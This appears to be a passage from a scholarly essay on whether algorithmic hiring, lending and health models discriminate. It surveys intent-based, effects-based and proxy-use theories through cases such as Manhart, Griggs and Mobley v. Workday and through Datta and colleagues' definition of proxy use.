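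One of the Court's examples partly closes this gap. An employer asks applicants to tick a single box if they are Black or Catholic, and rejects everyone who ticks it. He never learns any particular applicant's race or religion, but he still discriminates, because he deliberately set a rule that depends on them. By the same reasoning, the company cannot excuse itself by saying that it did not know Ana's sex, though it might by saying that it did not know the rule. That excuse would fail under Hellman's causal reading of "because of", but a judge who gave the word "intentionally" separate weight might accept it.

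People can also disagree about which one thing to change. Bostock's employer wanted to compare him with a woman attracted to women, whom it would also have fired, and the Court refused. Ana's CV has no field for sex, so experimenters would have to change something else. They could change only her first name, change the netball club and the career gap as well, or leave the CV alone and change only the model's internal representation of her sex. These experiments could give different answers, and *Bostock* does not determine which of them a court should prefer.

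### Accuracy is no defence

In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the department broke Title VII by making women contribute 14.84 per cent more to its pension plan than men on the same salary. The department charged women more because they live longer on average, so the same monthly pension costs more to provide.

Nobody disputed the statistics, and women as a group got their extra contributions back through longer retirements. But many women would not outlive the average man, so they would take home less pay throughout their careers and get nothing in return. The Court reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, so even a true generalisation about women could not justify charging each of them more.

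The department replied that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The Court answered that group insurance always involves subsidies. Healthy workers help pay for the care of sick ones, and single workers for the pensions of married ones, and those arrangements seem fairer only because people are used to them. The Court added that actuaries could surely find differences in life expectancy between races too, yet Title VII was meant to make race irrelevant to employment. The statute also contains no defence based on cost. Chief Justice Burger dissented on this point, arguing that employers cannot know when any particular worker will die, so anyone running a workable pension scheme has good reason to rely on tables whose accuracy actuaries have repeatedly confirmed.

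The Court refused to order refunds, partly because conscientious administrators could have believed that their scheme was lawful, and partly because the cost might have fallen on other pensioners. This outcome fits well with Moreau's distinction between wronging someone and deserving blame for it. However, the administrators knew that their formula used sex and were mistaken only about the law, whereas Ana's prospective employer did not know that its model used sex.

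In 1991 Congress made a more specific rule that forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The main target was race-norming, in which public employment agencies reported each score as a percentile within the applicant's own racial group. A Black applicant could then rank higher than a White applicant with the same number of correct answers. The agencies meant to help minority applicants, but the ban contains no exception for good motives or for accuracy.

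The ban is harder to apply to Ana's case. "Adjust" and "alter" suggest that a result exists before somebody changes it, but the model never gave her a 71. A judge might also doubt that software for scoring CVs is an employment test. If it is, the company could not cancel the deduction by lowering women's cut-off from 70 to 67, because the ban expressly forbids different cut-offs for men and women. On a literal reading, the statute therefore prohibits this repair more clearly than it prohibits the model's hidden deduction.

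### Who could intend what a model does

A court that requires proof of intent has to find someone who had it. *Beyond Intent* considers who that could be when a judge uses sentencing software. The software has no intentions, and the judge does not control which factors it weighs. The developers choose the training data and the goal, but if the system is complex, they may be unable to explain its choices or may not be responsible for exactly how it reaches them. Ana's case is similar, with the company in the judge's place.

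An employer can be responsible for discrimination that somebody else carries out. Arizona let its employees put part of their wages into retirement plans run by insurers the state had selected. All of these insurers used separate tables for men and women that gave women smaller monthly payments for the same contributions. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held the state responsible, even though the insurers did the calculations. Five justices agreed that if no insurer offered equal terms, the state would still have to provide the benefit itself or not offer it.

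The company therefore could not avoid liability simply by blaming the firm that sold it the model. But in *Norris*, the insurers used sex openly in their tables, and Arizona had signed contracts with those insurers. The decision makes an employer responsible for a supplier's rule without settling whether a rule that neither knew about counts as intentional.

That question is easier to answer if the company learns about the deduction from an audit and keeps the model to save money. The company still has no purpose of harming women in the sense that *Feeney* requires, but neither did the department in *Manhart*. The department knew that its formula charged women more and kept applying it, which was enough to violate Title VII. The company is now in much the same position. It would have a weak argument if it said that it only tolerates the deduction as a side effect of a useful tool, as Massachusetts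 tolerated the harm that its veterans' preference did to women. Massachusetts based its ranking on veteran status, whereas the model uses its representation of sex to calculate the score.

Knowingly continuing a practice that relies on sex is therefore not the same as acting with that purpose, but it can meet Title VII's requirement of intentional reliance on sex. It is less clear how the law treats a company that suspects a problem and avoids testing for it, because the judgments discussed here all concern employers or governments that knew which rule they were applying.

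### Direct discrimination without intent

Weerts and colleagues explain that under European law, a claimant alleging direct discrimination does not have to prove intent or moral fault. An employer generally cannot defend direct discrimination as proportionate, though age is the main exception. British law developed alongside EU law and takes much the same approach.

In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre turned down a pregnant woman whom its selection committee considered the best candidate, because it feared having to cover her sick pay without help from its insurer. No men had applied, but the European Court of Justice still found direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. The centre's financial motive did not justify the refusal, and she did not have to prove that the centre was at fault.

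In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*, decided the same year, Mr and Mrs James, both 61, went swimming at a council pool. The council let people of state pension age in free. Its rule didn't mention sex, but pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mrs James paid nothing and her husband paid 75p. Although the council had wanted to help pensioners, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by three votes to two that this was direct discrimination, because Mr James would have swum free but for his sex.

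*Test-Achats* (2011) is the nearest European counterpart of *Manhart*. An EU directive prohibited insurers from using sex to set premiums and benefits, but let countries permit differences based on accurate actuarial data. A Belgian consumer association challenged this exception. The European Court of Justice struck it down, effective 21 December 2012, because an exception with no time limit worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. The insurers used sex openly, so the court did not settle what happens when a model infers it.

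Weerts and colleagues divide direct discrimination into two kinds. Inherent discrimination occurs when a decision depends on a criterion inextricably linked to a protected attribute, as pregnancy is to sex. Subjective discrimination occurs when the attribute influences a decision maker's mental processes, even unconsciously. To find inherent discrimination in a model, they propose checking both that a criterion can stand in for the attribute and that the model uses it to treat someone worse.

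If Ana's model always inferred sex correctly, its three-point deduction would resemble the pension-age rule in *James*. In practice, a model that relies on verbs, hobbies and career gaps will mistake some men for women and deduct points from them. If it made enough of these mistakes, a court would probably stop treating the pattern as inseparable from sex, and the company could then try to justify the deduction under the rules on indirect discrimination.

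The deduction may seem to fit subjective discrimination better. A manager may hold Ana's sex against her without noticing, and a tribunal has to infer this from his questions, his notes and his treatment of other candidates. The model likewise represents her as a woman and scores her lower for it, and an experimenter can observe this more directly than a tribunal can observe a manager's thoughts. Occasional errors about a candidate's sex matter less here, since a manager who rejects someone because he believes she is a woman has let sex influence him, even if he is sometimes mistaken.

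Weerts and colleagues nevertheless leave subjective discrimination out of their proposal. Judges have dealt with unconscious bias by intuition, asking in each case whether a person acted on grounds of the attribute, and have produced no clear test that an engineer could apply to a machine. Such a test would be needed because traces of a person's sex may affect almost every score, and a court would have to decide how much influence is too much.

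The resemblance also does not show that anyone treated Ana's sex as a reason, but that may not matter much in a legal system that doesn't require intent. A claimant could also drop the comparison and rely on the reasoning in *James*, since Ana would have had an interview but for her sex.

### What a court could do with internal evidence

The value of an intervention on a model's activations varies from test to test.

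| Test | What an intervention could show | What a judge would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory purpose | The model lowers women's scores because of their sex | Why people adopted or kept the model |
| Classification | The model sorts by sex, even if group totals are equal | Whether a rule that nobody wrote is a classification |
| But-for causation under Title VII | Ana would have had an interview if the model had taken her for a man | Whether the employer also has to know |
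| 1991 ban on adjusted scores | The size of the deduction | Whether the deduction alters a test result |
| European and British direct discrimination | Sex, or something inseparable from it, lowered the score | How close the link to sex has to be |

Such evidence could be decisive in a direct discrimination claim once a court had accepted that the criterion was close enough to sex. It could also be decisive in a Title VII claim if the judge thought but-for causation was sufficient, or in a classification claim if courts came to treat learned rules as covert classifications. It is merely relevant in a dispute about purpose, where the date of the audit report might matter more than the experiment because it would show when the company found out.

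No court seems to have decided yet whether evidence from a model's activations can prove discrimination. The closest case is probably *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin court had violated his right to due process, rather than equal protection, by sentencing him with the help of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending and takes gender into account. *Beyond Intent* recounts that the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted greater accuracy as a sufficient neutral reason for considering gender, although a similar argument had failed under Title VII in *Manhart*. The court also found too little evidence that the sentencing judge had relied on gender, so it looked for discrimination in the judge's reasoning rather than in the program's calculations. Loomis could hardly have offered evidence about those calculations, because the algorithm was a trade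 secret.

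## The case for judging by effects

People who judge discrimination by its effects care about who loses a job, a loan or medical care. To them, a model's internal use of sex or race matters only so far as it changes those outcomes. An outsider with the right records can count who gets low scores even when the program's calculations are secret. On this view, that count is at least as good as evidence of how the program works.

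### Harm as the measure

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defends a view of this kind in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014). He examines worse treatment of people who belong to a socially salient group, meaning one that affects how people deal with each other across much of life. He argues that when such treatment is wrong, it is wrong because it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it. He also gives more weight to harms suffered by people who are already badly off.

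The theory applies easily to a machine that has no attitudes, since losing an interview harms the applicant whoever or whatever caused it. It can also explain why race and sex matter more than eye colour. If one eccentric employer rejects a man for his green eyes, he can apply elsewhere, but a woman may find that every firm in her trade prefers men, so her losses add up.

Ana is a hard case for this theory. She found a better job within a week, so if an interview would have led her to accept the company's offer, the three-point deduction left her better off. Beth lost nothing either. Someone who judges by effects can accept both results and still condemn the policy, because it takes an interview from every woman who would otherwise have scored 70, 71 or 72, and most of them will not find something better. But the theory cannot easily explain what complaint Ana herself has. A defender could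 count the loss of a fair chance as a harm in its own right, but the more such things count as harms, the less the theory differs from the theories of respect and freedom it was supposed to replace.

Counting harms is also different from counting approvals. The masking bank approves 50 people in each group, but the Black applicants it refuses wanted a loan and the White applicants it refuses mostly did not. Anyone who judges the bank by the harm its refusals do would object to it without looking inside its model. Only the variant that sorts by house number avoids this objection, because both groups lose the same number of wanted loans. It is hard to call that variant wrong on a harm-based theory, because for every applicant who would have done better under the reverse rule, another from the same group would have done worse.

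### Adding to an earlier injustice

Hellman's account of demeaning treatment depends on what an act expresses, but she has a separate argument that gives effects more weight. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), she argues that people have a reason not to make an earlier injustice worse, even if they had no part in it. Suppose an insurer learns that women whose partners beat them tend to die younger, and charges them more for life insurance. The insurer did not cause the violence, and its estimate of their risk may be accurate, but it uses the violence as a reason to impose a second loss on the same women.

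Hellman's argument is only partly about effects. Two people who lose the same job for lack of a diploma suffer the same harm, but her argument applies only to the one whose missing diploma results from injustice. It also does not depend on whether a model represents anyone's race or sex. If managers used to mark women down unfairly, and a model trained on their records now scores women lower, the company is passing on the old injustice however the model calculates the scores.

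Almost every qualification reflects past injustice to some degree, so a strict ban on compounding it would leave employers with few criteria for selection. It would also hold the latest firm to deal with the victims responsible for what a school board did decades earlier. Hellman replies that compounding injustice is a reason against a requirement, but not a decisive one. Weighing that reason means finding out how much the employer gains from the requirement and whether a less harmful one would work as well. American courts ask similar questions in disparate-impact cases.

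### From *Griggs* to a three-step claim

Before Title VII took effect on 2 July 1965, Duke Power's plant in Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs elsewhere in the plant. That day, the company began requiring newcomers to the other departments to pass two general aptitude tests as well as hold a high school diploma. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of White men in the state had finished high school, against 12 per cent of Black men, many of whom had attended inferior segregated schools. Employees who had joined the better-paid departments before these rules and met neither requirement continued to do satisfactory work.

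The lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court still ruled against it, reasoning that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made claims based on effects harder to win by requiring workers to disprove the employer's justification. Congress reversed that part of the decision in 1991 and wrote disparate impact into the statute.

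A worker bringing a claim must now first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer proves this, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs as well with less disparity.

Whether the company that rejected Ana would get past the first step depends on how many people applied and how many were near the cut-off, even though the model is the same in every case. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 200 of each would reach the cut-off without the deduction. If 45 of those women would have scored 70 to 72, the deduction puts them below the cut-off, and the company interviews 200 men and 155 women. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the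 best group's rate is evidence of disparate impact, and here the women's rate is 77.5 per cent of the men's. But if only 30 women fall in that band, their rate is 85 per cent of the men's. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve, so a court might well see no case to answer, even though 30 women lost an interview because they are women.

Even under impact law, courts do not look only at final totals. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency gave a written test that Black candidates failed more often, then promoted enough of the Black candidates who passed to give Black candidates the higher overall promotion rate. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the favourable total did not excuse the test. If an employer used the masking bank's rule, a lawyer could argue by analogy that the rule's treatment of keen applicants is a separate practice that accepts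 every keen White applicant and no keen Black applicant. It is uncertain whether a judge would let a lawyer divide a single model in that way.

### A health program that left race out

An examiner who looks for race inside a model could easily miss a racial disparity in its effects. In the best-known example, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that American hospitals used to pick out patients for extra help with complex illnesses, and reported the results in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. The program did not receive race as an input. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

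The program predicted each patient's costs over the next year, which its developers used as a measure of need. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, in part because they had poorer access to care. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity in selection would raise the Black share of chosen patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. In a version they worked on with the manufacturer, which predicted health as well as cost, the excess of illness among Black patients at the same score was 84 per cent lower.

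A model could do this without representing race at all, just by learning, correctly, that people who have spent little tend to go on spending little. Anyone who thinks the only wrong is the internal use of a protected attribute would have to say that the program treated these patients properly, which is very hard to believe. The example also fits Hellman's argument, since the program gave patients less care because they had faced barriers to care before.

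The study also shows how judging by effects can go wrong. A developer who compared predicted costs with later costs would have found the program fair. The researchers found the problem because they had records of the patients' health and thought to use those instead of later costs.

### Whether algorithms suit impact law

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that algorithms make disparate impact easier to prove, contrary to what many legal scholars expect. A hiring manager may judge the same résumé differently before and after lunch, whereas an algorithm applies the same criteria with the same weights to everyone. A language model's answers vary somewhat, but the pattern over many applicants is stable. Kim and Eisler cite an experiment in which language models evaluated about 361,000 résumés over 500 iterations and showed consistent racial and gender disparities.

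A tester can also rerun an algorithm with altered inputs. This helps workers name the particular practice they are challenging, a requirement that many have failed to meet. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together because thousands of managers had used their discretion in different ways. A single model that scores everyone is easier to name. Proposing an alternative is also easier, because an engineer can drop a field or retrain the model and measure the difference, which isn't possible with a manager's judgment.

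Kim and Eisler call their third property flatness, meaning that a model is one fixed process, without the overlapping motives, moods and office culture that shape a manager's decision. They therefore think its opacity is no obstacle to a claimant, who can run the model on a set of applicants and compare the results by race without knowing how it works. Courts could never inspect human minds either, and they developed impact law to deal with outcomes rather than mechanisms. Opacity should instead hurt the employer, because a company that cannot explain its model will struggle to prove that the model is necessary.

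If they are right, applicants' lack of information explains why few successful cases have followed. People often do not know that an algorithm scored them, and they do not see other applicants' results. Kim and Eisler would let testers sue after submitting invented applications, make employers report outcomes by group, and give regulators access to aggregate results, though not to source code. Besides measuring disparities, testers could expose the masking bank, despite its equal totals, by submitting two invented applications that differ only in postcode. They could do this without inspecting the model's internals.

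Swisher is less hopeful in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*. If a model combines a hundred features, some of which track race, the disparity may not come from any single feature, so a claimant cannot say which practice is at fault. Kim and Eisler would answer that the whole model is the practice. That settles the first step of a claim, identifying the practice, but may make the second easier for employers, who can defend a useful model as a whole without defending each thing it has learned.

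Swisher would use information theory to measure how much a decision reveals about a person's race, instead of searching for a practice. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether anyone "used" race. At the bank that approves every White applicant and no Black one, the decision reveals the applicant's race completely, which is one bit of information. It reveals zero bits at the masking bank, so the measure misses masked use. The measure can also make ordinary disparities look tiny. The company that interviews 200 of 1,000 men and 155 of 1,000 women fails the four-fifths rule, but its figure is about 0.0025 bits because most applicants of either sex get rejected. Lawmakers would have to set the threshold very low to catch that disparity.

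### From intent to impact

Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, similarly favor impact law, but with much less optimism. They describe a lender whose model has no race field but predicts default from where people shop, bank and live, which partly reflects segregation and unequal wealth. A court would probably find neither a discriminatory purpose nor, on the Supreme Court's narrow definition, a racial classification. In a 1991 case about jury selection, Justice O'Connor wrote that correlation with race, no matter how close, does not make a reason racial.

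So impact law is the main kind of law left that can reach such a lender. Two of these scholars, Ralph Richard Banks and Victor Wu, argue for the same change of approach in a longer article, *From Intent to Impact*, partly on practical grounds. As systems grow more complicated, it gets harder to infer what anyone intended from what a model does, but no harder to count who gets loans and jobs.

Yet Banks and colleagues also think that impact law needs rebuilding. When Congress passed the Civil Rights Act, employers often excluded people for reasons that had nothing to do with the work, so removing a barrier tended to improve both fairness and selection. But in an unequal society, a predictive model may produce larger disparities as it becomes more accurate. Groups can also differ in how often a model selects their members, how often it makes mistakes about them, or what a given score means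 for them, and a model that equalises one of these will usually fail to equalise another. Courts have said little about how to choose among these measures, and an opponent of effects tests can fairly ask which effect should be decisive.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley's case is the main test so far. Mobley is Black, over forty and has a disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's screening software, and that all of them rejected him, sometimes at two in the morning. Swisher recounts that the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and left those based on disparate impact.

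The Northern District of California (2025) gave preliminary approval for applicants over forty to pursue an age-discrimination claim together, because Mobley had adequately alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen them. Workday argued that the federal age-discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts have taken that position. Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument on 6 March 2026 (Bussing, *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). In June she allowed a claim that the software can screen people out by "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

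More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to split it into individual suits, and opposed wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports Workday's argument that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. If that is correct, the software is much less uniform than Kim and Eisler suppose, and the claimants could face the problem that defeated the women at Wal-Mart. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

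Nobody has yet established in court whether Workday's software disadvantages any group. Workday said in a statement printed by Claims Journal that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Applicants who rely on disparate impact do not have to disprove this claim about internal use, because the software could reject older people at a higher rate without good reason even if the claim is true.

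### Effects as a sign of intent

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, rejects this reading of Title VII. Its opinion of 9 June 2026 treats unequal results as a means to "smoke out" employers who probably discriminated on purpose. If an employer uses a pointless requirement that happens to exclude Black applicants, and turns down a better one that would cost nothing, a wish to exclude them starts to look like the most likely explanation. The Office argues that without that inference, Title VII has no wrong to correct, because the statute guarantees equal treatment, not equal results.

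The Office's deeper worry is how employers will try to avoid liability. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others. An employer that fears liability for unequal results alone will try to even them out, and may do so by hiring or promoting people according to race. New Haven's fire department held a promotion exam on which White candidates did better, and then threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case if it had used the results. Citing *Callais* for support, the Office concludes that a government that may not discriminate by race may not pressure employers to do so either.

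The Office makes three corrections. First, it wants courts to accept any practice that is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose, and to presume that ordinary selection procedures are job-related. Second, it would require workers to prove, from the start of a case, that the particular practice caused the disparity rather than outside factors. Third, workers would have to identify an alternative that works equally well, taking its cost into account, and would lose if the employer could reasonably dispute that it does.

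This is a coherent account of why unequal results might matter to someone who thinks that only intentional discrimination is wrong. It is harder to defend as a reading of the statute, because the Office's list of presumptively job-related requirements includes aptitude tests and high-school graduation, the same requirements the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Office replies that Duke Power's segregated jobs and the date it introduced its tests pointed to a serious risk of intentional discrimination. But the Court decided the case on the basis that there was no such intent. The presumption also shifts back to workers much of the burden that Congress placed on employers in 1991.

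Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue in a November reply, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), that the Office has misdescribed how an impact claim works. An employer does not lose just because its workforce fails to match the population, and the text of Title VII does not require racial proportionality. An employer can keep a requirement that produces a large disparity if the requirement is justified. They add that the Office offers no evidence that the law forces employers to discriminate, and that it has manufactured a conflict between the impact standard and the Constitution while ignoring decades of Supreme Court decisions that applied the standard.

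Kim and Johnson seem to have the stronger argument about the text. The pressure on employers is harder to dismiss, because *Ricci* shows that at least one employer gave in to it. But the case does not show that the pressure is general, or that employers can relieve it only by sorting people by race. Duke Power, for example, could have relieved it by dropping its tests for everybody.

### What the federal government has given up

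President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop relying on disparate impact as far as they could. That December, the Justice Department repealed its impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Banks and colleagues point out that private parties had been unable to bring impact claims under the statute behind those rules since 2001, which left only agency enforcement. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, adopted a plan in June 2026 that puts disparate treatment first. The commission's only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools with biases built in. Three days after its opinion on employment, the Office of Legal Counsel issued another denying that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates impact liability. The consumer-credit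 regulator's repeal took effect in July.

For employment, the statute and the court decisions are still in place. An opinion from the Office does not bind judges, and a later administration can withdraw it. As Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, workers can therefore still sue, though mostly without the government's help. Crowell & Moring predicts in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* that the Commission will just send people who complain of disparate impact a letter permitting them to sue. Losing the government's help matters most to applicants who cannot afford to find out what a model did to everyone else. The Office also left age discrimination out of its opinion, so its reasoning does not cover the largest group in *Mobley*.

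State law covers some discrimination involving AI. Illinois makes it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, as Kim and Eisler note. According to Mills, Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from defending against a discrimination claim by citing their use of AI. In *Mobley*, Judge Lin has allowed applicants living outside California to rely on California law because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there.

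### What evidence from inside a model could add

Under *Griggs*, a worker can win without knowing anything about a model's internals. The Office's stricter version would make such knowledge much more useful. Suppose an auditor reruns the 2,000 applications without the three-point deduction, and the number of women who get interviews rises from 155 to 200. That is better proof of cause than any comparison of hiring figures, because the applicants, their schooling and the job market are the same in both runs.

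The model without the deduction is also a ready-made alternative. If it predicts performance just as well and costs nothing extra, the Office regards an employer's refusal to use it as a sign of intentional discrimination. But the worker's claim would probably fail if the deduction makes predictions slightly better or switching it off takes expensive engineering.

An employer's defence depends largely on what counts as the practice. The employer can easily call CV scoring job-related, and the Office thinks a court should presume that it is. Deducting points because an applicant is a woman would be far harder to defend. The Office insists that workers name a particular practice, and an auditor who has isolated that deduction can name one more precisely than any claimant could before. However, a worker with evidence this good might prefer to allege disparate treatment, because business necessity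 is no defence to that.

Nobody had refused an alternative before the audit, so the experiment becomes evidence of intent mainly through what the employer does after seeing the results.

Employers could use the same methods to defend themselves. If an audit shows that a model makes no use of race, its unequal results look innocent, and the Office reads the law as allowing innocent disparities. The hospital program might well have passed the Office's test, because predicting cost is a rational business purpose and the program did not need race to do it. Critics could have proposed predicting health instead, but a hospital trying to control spending could reply that this would not serve its purpose equally well. If the Office's test governed medical care, the Black patients in that study would probably have had no claim.

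## The case that only some proxy use is wrong

Most lenders ask about income, and income differs on average between racial groups in the United States. Few people think a lender wrongs its applicants just by asking, but many would object to a lender that used postcodes to separate Black applicants from White ones, even if it approved the same number of each. Someone who accepts the first practice and objects to the second thinks the way a model reaches its decisions matters, but that using a protected attribute or a stand-in for it is not always wrongful. They need a definition of use and a way to tell acceptable uses from wrongful ones.

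### Defining proxy use

Datta and colleagues give the most exact definition of proxy use. They treat a model as a program and replace a step inside it with a variable, X, that stands for the step's result. The program makes proxy use of a protected attribute, Z, if X is strongly associated with Z and changing X alone would change the output in at least one case.

X is a perfect proxy for Z only if each can be worked out from the other. It doesn't matter which value stands for which group, so a step that produces 1 for White applicants and 0 for Black applicants is as good a proxy as one that does the reverse.

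The two-way rule requires that race predict the proxy, even though people use proxies to predict race. If one-way prediction were enough, even the bank that sorts by suburb would be using race, because postcode reveals race there. Under the two-way rule it is not, because an applicant's race does not reveal which of two postcodes they live in. The rule also identifies which part of a feature is the proxy. If only the last digit of a postcode tracks race, the proxy is that digit and not the whole postcode.

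Tschantz tests the rule on a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women. You can tell a member's sex from their locker number, but not their locker number from their sex, so the number is not a proxy under this definition. Datta and colleagues told him that a program could use the number to work out which changing room the member uses, and that this result would be a proxy. Their answer depends on the program containing such a step.

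Real proxies are imperfect, so Datta and colleagues also score association from 0 to 1:

association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z)

Here H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X, measured in bits, that remains for someone who knows Z. H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows X, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about both together. Influence here is the chance that a person's decision changes when X is replaced with the value for another person chosen at random. An auditor sets a minimum for each score, and a step that reaches both minimums counts as proxy use.

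At the masking bank, the step that separates White postcodes from Black ones has an association of 1. Its influence is 0.5, because a randomly chosen applicant comes from the other group half the time, and the swap then always reverses the decision. At the suburban bank, the step that checks for a suburb has an association of 0. But that bank's program also contains the full postcode, which scores 0.5 for both association and influence. If the city had 100 equally populated postcodes instead of four, the association would drop to 0.15. So whether the suburban bank passes can depend on the auditor's minimum and on how many postcodes the city has.

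### Identical decisions, different programs

Under this definition, the way a program is written can determine whether it uses race. Datta and colleagues chose this approach because they had proved that a definition based only on inputs and outputs cannot have four properties that all seem reasonable:

- A program uses an attribute if it receives the attribute as an input and changing that input can change the output.
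- It still uses the attribute if it works it out from other inputs instead of receiving it.
- Adding an input that the program ignores makes no difference.
- A program does not use an attribute if its inputs are statistically independent of that attribute.

An invented example shows how these conflict. A company wants to store applicants' race in a disguised form. For each applicant, a computer tosses a fair coin and saves the result as a key. If the coin lands heads, the computer saves a code of 1 for a White applicant and 0 for a Black one. If it lands tails, the computer swaps the codes. Neither the key nor the code reveals anything about race on its own, but together they reveal it exactly.

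Two banks buy these records. One bank's program combines the key and the code to recover the applicant's race, uses the key again to turn race back into the code, and approves everyone whose code is 1. The other bank's program reads the code directly and applies the same rule, so the two programs make the same decision about every possible applicant. By the first two properties, the longer program uses race, because it computes race and feeds it into a later step. By the last two, the shorter program does not use race, because it relies only on a code that is independent of race. A definition based only on inputs and outputs gives the same answer for both programs, so it violates at least one property. Datta and colleagues avoid the conflict by looking at the programs' steps, since only the longer program has a step that produces the applicant's race.

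An applicant to one of these banks seems to have no complaint that an applicant to the other would lack. They would get the same answer at both banks, and would still do so if their race, key or code had been different. A clerk who looked up everyone's race and then cancelled it out would invite questions about his attitude, which matters on Eidelson's theory, but a program has no attitude. The program's extra steps could be evidence about the people who wrote it, or a warning that one careless edit would leave the bank deciding by race, but they do not make today's decisions any worse.

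The masking bank and the suburban bank would give some applicants different answers. But a programmer could hide the masking bank's proxy without changing any of its decisions. Its program first checks whether the postcode is a White one and then checks the applicant's interest. The programmer could replace these checks with a list of four approved combinations: W1 and keen, W2 and keen, B1 and not keen, B2 and not keen. No step would then separate all the White applicants from all the Black ones. The strongest remaining proxy would be the full postcode, at 0.5, so an auditor whose minimum was 0.6 would fail the original program and pass the rewritten one.

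Datta and colleagues acknowledge that a determined adversary could defeat their method, which assumes that the firm cooperates. The method can also miss many weak proxies spread across a program, even when their combined influence is strong. These limits are acceptable in a way of finding suspicious steps, but not in an account of what wrongs people, because rewriting a program should not cancel anyone's complaint. Someone who wants to treat the masking bank and its copy alike in every such case has to give up one of the four properties. The best one to give up is probably the rule that working out an attribute always counts as using it, even if a later step cancels the result.

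### The judgment left to the oracle

Datta and colleagues count proxy use as discrimination only when it is judged inappropriate. Their software passes each instance to a "normative judgment oracle", which makes that judgment. In computer science, an oracle is a component that supplies answers by a method the theory doesn't explain. Here it stands for human experts applying law or ethics. A program discriminates by proxy if the oracle rejects at least one of its proxy uses.

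Their examples suggest how an oracle might rule. They expect it to reject their income model's use of relationship status, since "husband" and "wife" indicate sex. They also trained a model on 125 Japanese credit applications without giving it the applicants' sex, and the model first tested whether the applicant was jobless. Joblessness was weakly associated with sex (0.020), and they suggest that business necessity could excuse its use. They note that US law does not treat voluntary traits such as hairstyle as proxies for race, however closely the two correlate. In their companion paper on privacy, they suggest that a lender could use applicants' income and expenses even where these stand in for health, because both bear directly on whether applicants can repay.

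These rulings rest on necessity, choice and relevance, which can conflict. Relationship status might predict income very well, and people usually choose to marry. Datta and colleagues do not rank these reasons, because they assume that the oracle already exists. Engineers can sensibly leave that judgment to others, but the moral question remains open. The oracle could forbid almost nothing, by accepting any profitable proxy, or enforce the view that use is always wrong, by rejecting every proxy.

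Fixing a rejected use also involves a judgment about degree. The repair software replaces part of the program with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy least while bringing association or influence below the limit. The repaired income model still uses relationship status, but with much less influence, because the software changed a later step that used education. Someone who thinks that a model wrongs people whenever it uses their sex could not accept that repair.

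It also matters who decides which features count as sufficiently linked to race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that courts and litigators no longer have sole control over this, because technology companies now make many of those decisions when they build their systems.

### Part-time work and car insurance

*Learning to Discriminate* (2022), a chapter on criminal sentencing, considers software that never receives defendants' race but learns a perfect proxy for it. The chapter argues that this is a problem under some explanations of why discrimination is wrong. Imperfect proxies are harder to judge, and several scholars have tried to say which are objectionable.

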